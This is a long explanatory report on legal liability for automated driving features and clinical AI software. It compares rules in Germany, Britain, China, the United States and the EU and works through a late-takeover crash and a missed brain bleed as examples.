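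Article 97 makes the manufacturer or importer responsible if a vehicle breaks a traffic rule while its automated function is active. *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving* explains that a company must prove any claim that the function was unrelated to the violation. Companies would also have to prevent the function from being activated outside its design conditions. At Level 2, J3016 leaves the driver to decide when to activate the function, and the draft's rule would not change this because it covers only automated driving.

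The draft's chapter on automated driving requires companies to train owners and give them instructions for emergencies. But it imposes no duty to respond to a takeover request and doesn't distinguish Level 3 cars from Level 4 cars. The chapter also has no separate rule on compensation, so compulsory insurance would pay first, as it does for ordinary cars, and fault would determine how the drivers or owners of two colliding vehicles share the rest.

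On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published guidance for judges that fills some of these gaps with existing law. Its 24 articles cover many kinds of AI disputes. Tian Yongwei, a lawyer whom 郑 quotes, divides the rules on vehicles into four layers.

| Layer | When it applies | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic liability | Any crash involving assisted or automated driving | The party responsible for the crash, after insurance |
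| Product defect | A defect in the vehicle caused the crash | Manufacturer or seller, without proof of carelessness |
| Combined fault | A defect and the driver's fault together caused the harm, in a car with assistance | Driver and manufacturer or seller |
| Misleading claims | A company misdescribed the level, intelligence, performance or use of the vehicle | Manufacturer or seller |

At the first layer, a court decides how much responsibility each side of the collision bears, as if the cars were ordinary ones. At the second, it then decides whether the driver, the manufacturer or someone else on each side should bear the cost. The victim can therefore establish which side was at fault without waiting for a dispute about software to be resolved.

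The combined-fault layer suits cases such as *Benavides*. It relies on Article 1172 of the Civil Code, under which people who separately cause the same harm each pay their own share, or equal shares if nobody can determine the proportions. According to a commentary by the court's research office, reported by the financial news service Yicai, suing both parties helps a victim when the driver has too little money or insurance. The help is limited because, if each party owes only its own share, the victim can't collect the driver's unpaid share from the manufacturer.

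The court's rule applies only to driver assistance. Zhang Li, a law dean at China University of Political Science and Law, told Yicai that the court probably left out automated driving because the system drives and the car no longer has a driver. He added that the people inside might still have some duty to supervise the vehicle, which courts would have to settle in future cases. That question remains open for Level 3 users, who aren't driving but have to be ready to.

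Under the fourth layer, a false claim about a car's automation level can create liability even without a crash. According to Tian, a seller who presents a Level 2 system as "automated driving" may owe the buyer compensation, or a refund plus three times the price if the claim was fraudulent. Britain's 2024 Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorized car can drive itself.

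At Level 2, the person still takes the penalties. Tian Zhipeng, a former prosecutor, told 郑 that if a Level 2 car runs a red light by itself, the driver gets the fine and penalty points, and no current rule lets the manufacturer take them instead. The same principle applies to crime under a guiding case from the Supreme People's Court. In that case, a drunk man used a device that defeats the car's monitoring and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove for about twenty minutes. The court treated him as the driver, sentenced him to a month and a half of detention, and fined him 4,000 yuan.

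The court's guidance also lets judges order manufacturers, sellers and operators to hand over complete driving records when a case needs them. Ji Xuehong, who studies the car industry at North China University of Technology, had argued that companies should also carry more of the burden of proof because they hold the data, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper. The guidance on data doesn't go that far, so a claimant who gets the records may still have to prove what was wrong with the car.

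China's mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of these systems assumes that the driver continuously watches the traffic and controls the vehicle. The driver's expected role is therefore part of a binding standard, whereas China's general classification of Levels 0 to 5 is only recommended. In August 2026, Yicai reported China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

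### Who counts as the driver in the United States

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle safety, while the states regulate drivers and most questions of liability. States differ on who counts as the operator when a car drives itself. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the automated driving system the operator for the purposes of traffic law. Florida treats the system itself as the operator. In California, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who caused the technology to engage.

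Florida's rule protects a passenger from a speeding ticket, but a computer can't pay the ticket, so someone still has to identify the person or company responsible for the system. Widen and Koopman's proposed "computer driver" is more complete because it makes the manufacturer responsible. The Texas rule holds the system's owner responsible. The owner can pay, but may be the car's buyer, who can't repair the software.

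Police in California who saw an empty car make an illegal turn had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has let them issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the car's manufacturer. The manufacturer has to send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice is not itself a fine, but the department can use it when deciding whether to restrict the manufacturer's permit.

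California's permit rules classify a vehicle as "autonomous" if it meets the SAE definition of Level 3, 4 or 5, and a manufacturer needs a permit to test or deploy one on public roads. A Level 2 car needs no such permit. In 2020, Tesla told the state that its city-streets feature was Level 2, which kept the feature outside these rules, including the requirement to report to the state on automated test driving.

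Congress has not passed a general law that determines who is the driver of an automated vehicle. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from setting their own performance standards for automated vehicles, but the Senate did not pass its companion bill. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it would treat the company's self-driving system as the "driver" when interpreting certain federal equipment standards. That interpretation helped settle what equipment the car needed, but it did not determine who would pay for a crash.

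### A late takeover under three sets of rules

Suppose a Level 3 feature is driving a car at 100 km/h on a motorway, with the car's owner in the driver's seat. The feature signals the owner to take over within ten seconds. The owner puts down a tablet and takes the wheel after twelve. A second later, the car hits a van that has broken down in the lane with its hazard lights on, injuring the van's driver, who did nothing wrong.

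Two seconds at that speed is about 56 metres, which might have been enough to change lanes. But under Regulation 157, the car should have begun to slow down after ten seconds, and should have tried to avoid an imminent collision at any time. So the delay may have been the cause, but the car may also have failed to brake for the van, or the owner may have cancelled the braking by grabbing the wheel. An investigator would need the log to determine which happened.

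In Germany, the car's insurer pays first because the owner is strictly liable as keeper. The van's driver doesn't have to prove that the owner responded late. If the car was defective, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. It would not normally recover it from the owner for ordinary carelessness, because the policy covers that. A prosecutor could charge the owner with negligently causing injury, but would have to show that taking twelve seconds to respond was careless and that a faster response would have prevented the harm.

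In Britain, assuming that the 2024 Act is fully in force and the government has authorized the feature, the same insurer would pay whether the owner or the car was mainly to blame. The 2018 Act covers crashes that a self-driving vehicle only partly caused, so the van's driver could rely on it even though the owner was holding the wheel at the end. The insurer could then claim against the manufacturer or another liable company.

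The owner's immunity would have ended after ten seconds, so a prosecutor could charge the owner with careless driving for the last three seconds. A court would still have to decide whether the owner drove worse than a careful and competent driver would have. The authorised self-driving entity could also face consequences, because the car had to respond safely if the owner missed the deadline. A regulator could reasonably ask why a two-second delay ended in a collision.

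In China, police would probably hold the car's side wholly responsible for hitting a stopped vehicle. Compulsory insurance would pay first, then any commercial insurance, then whoever is liable on the car's side. The victim could also claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. The court's guidance doesn't explicitly cover cases where the owner's delay and a defect both contributed, because its part on combined fault mentions only driver assistance. A judge could still apply the Civil Code's general rule on separate causes.

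Current Chinese law gives the owner no special immunity from a penalty. Under the draft, the manufacturer would be responsible for any traffic violation while the function was active, unless it proved that the violation was unrelated to the function. But the draft doesn't specify whether the function is still active after the deadline passes or once the driver touches the wheel. A manufacturer could argue that the owner was driving during the last second, and the owner could reply that the car had already created the danger.

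| | Germany | Britain, once the 2024 Act is in force | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the van's side first? | Car's insurer | Car's insurer | Compulsory insurer, then commercial insurer |
| Whom can the payer pursue? | Manufacturer, if the car was defective | Manufacturer or anyone else liable to the victim | Manufacturer or seller, if the car was defective |
| Could the owner face a penalty? | Yes, if the delay was careless | Yes, for driving after the deadline | Yes under current law; unclear under the draft |
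| Does a deadline settle fault? | No | No, but it ends the owner's immunity | No |

The van's driver would get compensation from much the same source in all three countries, mostly without having to prove who was driving. The two seconds matter far more to the owner. In Britain, they determine whether the owner is immune or could be prosecuted, while in Germany they are only one piece of evidence about whether the owner delayed. Under the Chinese draft, the exact moment the function switched off might matter more.

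If the same feature were Level 2, there would be no legal deadline, because the owner would have been driving the whole time. The insurer would still pay the van's driver first in each country. But the owner would not be allowed to read a tablet and would have a much weaker defense if prosecuted. The manufacturer could still be liable for a defect, as Tesla was in *Benavides*.

### Why some laws use the levels and others don't

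California and several Chinese cities have written the levels, or their names, into their rules. A 2024 consultation draft of Beijing's rules on automated vehicles covered cars with "conditional", "high" and "full" automation, the usual names for Levels 3 to 5. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations use the same three names. If such a car has a driver, the regulations require the driver to compensate the victim first, and the driver can then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if the car was defective.

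Legislators have good practical reasons to use the SAE levels. Engineers already know what they mean, and a manufacturer that sells in many places would rather meet one definition than a different one in each place. The levels also suit trial permits, since an official has to decide which rules apply before there is much evidence of how the car performs. Writing a new definition takes time, and the result may be worse than what SAE's committee wrote.

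Writing the SAE levels into law creates two problems. First, manufacturers state the level of their own features, so they can affect which permits they need by describing a capable feature as Level 2. Second, SAE revises J3016, the standard that defines the levels. A statute that cites one edition keeps the old definitions after a revision, while a statute that automatically adopts new editions lets a private committee change the law.

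Britain wrote its own test partly because the levels describe a vehicle's design, while lawmakers needed a way to decide when a person could safely and fairly stop watching the road. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose 2022 report led to the Act, wanted a regulator to make that decision for each vehicle. The vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and a manufacturer's claim that it can isn't enough. This test comes much closer than the levels do to checking that people can do the task left to them.

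Germany avoided numbers for a different reason. Its strict liability system already protected victims whoever was at fault, so the 2017 amendment could concentrate on the driver's duties and leave most of that system alone. The drawback is that the duty to take over "without delay" is vague and gives a driver less certainty than a fixed transition period would. China's draft simply separates assistance from automation, which the public can probably understand, but it puts Levels 3 and 4 in the same category even though only Level 3 depends on a person to take over.

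Even with a separate legal test, a company can still understate what its car can do. In Britain, if a manufacturer never applies for authorisation, the person in the driving seat remains the driver, however capable the feature is. The marketing restrictions would stop the manufacturer from calling the car self-driving, but they would not make it take on the responsibilities of an authorised self-driving entity.

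## Rules and proposals for liability when clinicians use AI

Germany and Britain have special liability rules for automated vehicles, but a patient harmed by clinical software usually has to rely on ordinary malpractice and product liability law. Levels of autonomy don't appear in that law, but the software's role still affects what a careful clinician would have done and whom the patient can realistically sue.

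### Following or rejecting the software's advice

A doctor owes each patient the care that a competent doctor in the same specialty would give. American lawyers call this the standard of care, and expert witnesses usually tell the court what it required. Courts have not settled how AI advice affects this standard. In the ovarian cancer case that mock jurors judged, either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy harmed the patient. General legal principles suggest the following results for that case.

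| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | No |
| Standard | Unusual (rejected) | No, though this could change |
| Unusual | Unusual (accepted) | Yes, though this could change |
| Unusual | Standard (rejected) | Yes |

The dose given matters far more than whether it matched the software's advice, whereas the mock jurors gave considerable weight to agreement with the software. A doctor who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. If the software has correctly identified a patient who would do better on the unusual dose, that patient loses the benefit.

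The two middle rows could change if competent doctors start to rely on such software, because the standard of care depends on what competent doctors do. The doctor who accepts the unusual dose would probably gain protection before the doctor who rejects it lost any. In many states, a doctor is not negligent for using an approach that a respectable minority of the profession supports, so older practice can stay defensible for years. But accepting every recommendation will never be safe, because it would be careless by any standard to prescribe penicillin on the software's advice when the patient's record lists a penicillin allergy.

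A missed diagnosis can't be checked against a standard dose, so the experts argue about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the abnormality on that scan. An all-clear from the software doesn't excuse a radiologist who missed something obvious. If the software gave a warning and the radiologist dismissed it, that warning is evidence that the scan showed something worth examining.

A federal rule against discrimination in health care also requires American doctors to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA opposed the rule when it was proposed. Doctors can hardly meet this duty without knowing how accurate a program is for different groups of patients. Separate federal rules require developers of electronic record systems to give users certain information about the AI in them, which makes the duty easier to meet for that software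 than for a program bought elsewhere.

### When the hospital or the developer is liable

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, but the hospital may still have to pay if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient reasonably believed this. Both rules require someone at the hospital to have been negligent, and there may be no such person if software made the decision without a clinician.

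The patient would then have to show that the hospital itself was careless. Hospitals must check doctors' competence before letting them practise and again periodically, typically every two years. A lawyer could argue that a hospital owes similar care when it chooses software, and should review the program's past errors and test it on local patients. Judges may not want to treat a program like a member of staff. They could treat it like other equipment, but the law on equipment is also unsettled. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, which concerned defective jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a product the surgeon had chosen. The court left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implants, partly because a hospital has much less data than the FDA.

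That reasoning helps less with software the FDA has never reviewed. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* gives a patient another argument, because a manufacturer that must warn the hospital about a product's limits can expect the hospital to act on the warning.

Developers can be liable for negligence or for a defective product. For example, a company that trained a dosing program almost entirely on white patients, and did not warn buyers, might face claims over both the design and the lack of a warning. But American courts have hesitated to apply product liability to health care software. They have tended to regard it as a service that supports a doctor, who makes the decision.

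*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement, which the patient had no part in writing, left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are now concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does, so such clauses may not protect developers for long.

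### Software the FDA does not regulate

American law also uses the doctor's ability to check software to decide whether the FDA regulates it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
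- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of its advice independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on it.

Like an SAE level, the fourth condition depends on what the developer intends, so a program can meet it even if busy doctors never open the explanation. An explanation also may not be enough. In the experiments on automation bias, clinicians who could see which parts of an X-ray had influenced a biased model still followed its bad advice.

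The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version had treated a program that gave one specific recommendation as a device, on the theory that a doctor needs a list of options to exercise judgement. The agency now does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the program meets the other conditions. The FDA still regards software for urgent decisions as a device, because a clinician has no time to review its reasoning.

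The exemption strengthens the incentive, described by Lawton and colleagues, to present software as mere support for the doctor. The doctor may then be using a program that no regulator has tested.

FDA review can also limit a patient's right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of a device that has been through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed such claims for a device cleared through the easier 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Nearly all AI devices have used the 510(k) route, so their developers do not have this protection.

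The Court has not ruled on the De Novo route, which is for new products of low or moderate risk. The retinal screening system IDx-DR went through this route. If a future program that diagnoses without a doctor needs premarket approval because of its risk, its developer could be better protected from lawsuits than the maker of an assistive tool. A rule that ties liability to autonomy would instead make the developer of the autonomous program more liable.

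### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a law from 1985, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or on a remote server. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It doesn't cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

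Liability is strict, so patients have to prove that a defect injured them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. If a defect came from an update, or the lack of a safety update, within the developer's control, the developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared only after the sale. This closes part of Matthias's responsibility gap, because a company that kept control of a learning system can be liable even if nobody predicted what the system would do.

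The directive also lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant documents once a patient has presented a plausible case. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut either presumption.

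Under another rule, the developer's liability to the patient is not reduced when a defect and someone else's conduct, such as that of a doctor checking the software, together caused the injury. The developer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, but the patient doesn't have to wait for them to agree on shares. Many US states would instead limit each party's liability to its share of the fault, as the Florida jury did with Tesla.

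In most member states, developers can still defend themselves by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This might be a strong argument when a neural network fails in a way nobody expected. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The longer period could help a patient whose cancer a program missed.

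The directive does not change the standard of care for doctors, which each country sets for itself. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed second directive on claims that require proof of fault in using AI. From December, therefore, it may be easier in Europe to sue the developer than the doctor when both made the same mistake, although in the United States it is usually easier to sue the doctor.

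### Assigning liability by the software's role

Several people have proposed that liability should depend on the software's role, although nobody designed the medical autonomy scales mainly to settle lawsuits. Bitterman and her co-authors made the simplest proposal, that clinicians should be liable when they use assistive software and developers should be liable for autonomous software.

*The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) proposes four levels based on how much the software decides and how much it affects the relationship between doctor and patient. The levels link who has the authority to decide, what the doctor must tell the patient, and who is liable. Zhang rejects treating software as a legal person, so software cannot itself be liable under the proposal.

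Existing Chinese law explains why Zhang gives so much weight to informing patients. Doctors can be at fault for treating a patient badly or for failing to explain the treatment. Courts judge the treatment by what a reasonable doctor would do, and the explanation by what would matter to the patient. For surgery and special examinations or treatments, the doctor must explain the risks and alternatives and get clear consent.

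Zhang describes a patient whose eyelid drooped after a 1999 operation to remove a fatty lump. The surgery had been appropriate, and drooping was a known complication. The court still found against the hospital because the hospital had not clearly warned the patient of that complication, and the patient had lost the chance to refuse.

The same reasoning could apply to AI. Even if a hospital chose a good program and used it properly, it might still wrong a patient who would have wanted a human to make the diagnosis. None of the other medical scales covers what the patient knew. But doctors could also use disclosure to protect themselves. Zhang warns that they may describe so many possible risks that patients become anxious and find it harder to decide. A consent form also can't give patients a real choice if they have no other clinic nearby.

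Digital Diagnostics, the developer of IDx-DR, has put a role-based rule into practice without waiting for legislation. It accepts liability for injuries that result from the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance to cover them. This gives a general practitioner who cannot read a retinal photograph a good reason to use the product. The promise is also evidence of the system's quality, because a company that expected many mistakes could not afford to make it.

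The promise is feasible partly because the task is narrow enough for an insurer to estimate how often the system will be wrong. The same promise would be much harder to price for a chatbot that answers any medical question. A narrow task also limits what the developer has promised. If a patient has a different eye disease that a specialist would have noticed in the photograph, the system has not made a mistake at its task, and the patient may have no claim against the company.

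### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah is testing an arrangement in which the doctor's role changes over time. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The programme covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Under the announced terms, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the software can issue renewals in that class without a doctor approving each one first.

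In the AMA's billing classes, this would be roughly a move from Level I, where a doctor accepts or rejects a recommendation, to Level III, where treatment starts automatically. The software may not change between the 250th renewal and the 251st, but its level would, because the level depends on what the people around it do. An investigator would therefore need to know when in the trial a harmful renewal took place.

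Reviewing 250 cases can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if doctors found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 per thousand renewals, by the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. The real rate may be far lower, since renewing a drug that a patient already takes is safer than choosing a new one, but the first stage alone cannot establish that.

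Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, says that Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance and that Utah has considered sharing liability between the parties. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), he calls the insurance a sign that more technology companies will accept some liability, especially for partly autonomous uses. Insurance ensures that money is available, but it does not determine whether a particular prescription renewal was negligent. A court would still have to choose whether to compare the software with a careful doctor or ask whether the product was defective.

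### The American Medical Association's alternative

The AMA published a framework on 29 October 2026 proposing that responsibility should fall on whoever can best understand a tool's risks and prevent or reduce the harm. It gives distinct duties to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

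This applies the ability condition to everyone involved. A developer can test a program on different groups of patients, a hospital can choose the alert threshold, and a doctor can notice that the advice doesn't fit the patient. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation, a magazine for medical equipment specialists, that the party best able to reduce the risk will often be the developer, the vendor, or whoever installed or bought the technology.

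The AMA's principle can assign liability differently from a role-based rule, even for assistive software. If a program recommends a treatment using an outdated diagnosis that the doctor cannot see, a role-based rule would still hold the doctor liable for the final decision. The AMA's principle would instead place liability on the company or hospital that could have kept the data current.

The AMA followed the framework in November with a call for legislation. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants to protect physicians who use AI products as intended, and to require developers to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants to hold that organisation responsible for resulting errors. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms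 patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. These clauses can make the buyer cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues, which gives the vendor less reason to prevent the harm.

The AMA represents doctors, and its proposals would reduce their liability. In June 2026 it also adopted a policy that AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", according to its announcement. These positions are hard to combine, because if doctors insist on making the final decision, it seems reasonable to hold them responsible for making it carefully. At an AMA panel reported by Medical Economics, a trade magazine, one speaker told physicians that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes".

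The positions are compatible if legislators read "using the tool as intended" strictly. Most assistive products come with an instruction to check the result, so a doctor who accepted a recommendation without checking it would not have used the product as intended and would get no protection. Under a looser reading, a doctor could rely entirely on the software and blame the developer, and patients would lose the doctor's independent check.

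The principle is also less predictable than a rule based on role. In a lawsuit, each party will argue that another was better placed to prevent the harm, and resolving the dispute may take years of evidence about thresholds, training data and staffing. A doctor deciding whether to trust a recommendation can't know in advance who will be held liable.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because hospitals often cannot find flaws in software when they cannot inspect how it works. Tanner reports that Anderson, speaking at a health summit in New York, described a "standoff" between health systems and the companies that build the most advanced AI models over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Anderson said that health care providers are still the liable party in most states.

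A hospital might accept more liability if the software prevented enough harm. Suppose it now pays for a third of the injuries from missed diagnoses, and would pay for two-thirds if it adopted new software. It would save money only if the software cut the number of injuries by more than half. A hospital could therefore reject a program that prevented 40% of injuries, even though patients would be much better off.

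AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid after-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This position concerns regulation, but regulation and liability affect each other. If neither the developer nor the hospital monitors a program after it is installed, the doctor may be the only one who could notice that it has become less accurate.

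Agyei, who works at a teaching hospital in Ghana, proposes assigning duties for every stage of an AI system's life, from design and purchasing to monitoring and correction, and setting up ways to investigate incidents and compensate patients. The proposal separates legal liability from professional accountability, hospital governance and regulatory oversight. This is useful because a failure can call for several responses, some of which don't require proof of negligence, such as a hospital changing its alert threshold or a regulator demanding a correction.

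### One missed brain bleed under the competing rules

A woman comes to an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache. Her CT scan shows a small brain bleed. In the first version of the case, a radiologist misses the bleed, and so does software that checks the scan afterwards. In the second, the hospital uses a program authorised to read such scans alone, and the program wrongly reports the scan as clear, directly to the emergency doctor. In both, the doctor sends the woman home, and she suffers permanent brain damage.

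| Rule | Software as second reader | Software as only reader |
|---|---|---|
| Present US law | Radiologist if negligent, often with the hospital; developer is hard to sue | Hospital or emergency doctor if negligent; developer for a defect, unless federal law blocks the claim |
| EU product rules | Developer for a defect, even if the radiologist was also careless | Developer for a defect |
| Liability by role | Radiologist | Developer |
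| AMA's principle | Whoever could best have prevented the miss, possibly the radiologist | Probably the developer or hospital |

When the software is the second reader, an American lawyer would probably start with the radiologist and ask experts whether a competent colleague would have seen the bleed. The program analyses images, so it is a medical device however well it explains its results. If it was cleared through the 510(k) route, federal law generally would not block a claim against the developer. But the developer could argue that the radiologist was responsible for the diagnosis and had missed the bleed before the software analysed the scan.

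In Europe, that reply would not reduce what the developer owed the patient if she could prove a defect. Under the AMA's principle, the reply's effect would depend on what each party could have known. If the bleed was plainly visible, the radiologist was well placed to prevent the harm. If the developer knew that its program often missed small bleeds and had not told the hospital, the developer would share the responsibility.

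When the software is the only reader, the patient has no radiologist to sue. The emergency doctor may still have been negligent, since a sudden, severe headache can justify another test even after a clear scan. A role-based rule would hold the developer liable, and a developer that had made the same promise as Digital Diagnostics would accept that liability. If the hospital had bought a program authorised only as a second reader and used it alone to save money, the developer's promise would probably not cover that use, and the hospital would be the obvious defendant. Under Zhang's approach, it would also matter whether anyone told the patient that no radiologist would look at her scan.

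Replacing the radiologist with a program could also leave the patient without compensation for the same mistake. Courts judge a radiologist by how carefully they read the scan in question, so even a radiologist with an excellent record can be negligent once. Courts usually judge a product by its design and warnings. If the program misses one bleed in fifty, as its developer disclosed, and most radiologists miss more, a court might conclude that the program was not defective and that this was one of its expected misses.

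Widen and Koopman's "computer driver" suggests a way to close this gap. A court could ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed the program missed on this scan and, if so, make the developer pay, however good the program's overall record. The developer would then pay for the mistakes of even an excellent product, and would have to include that cost in the price.
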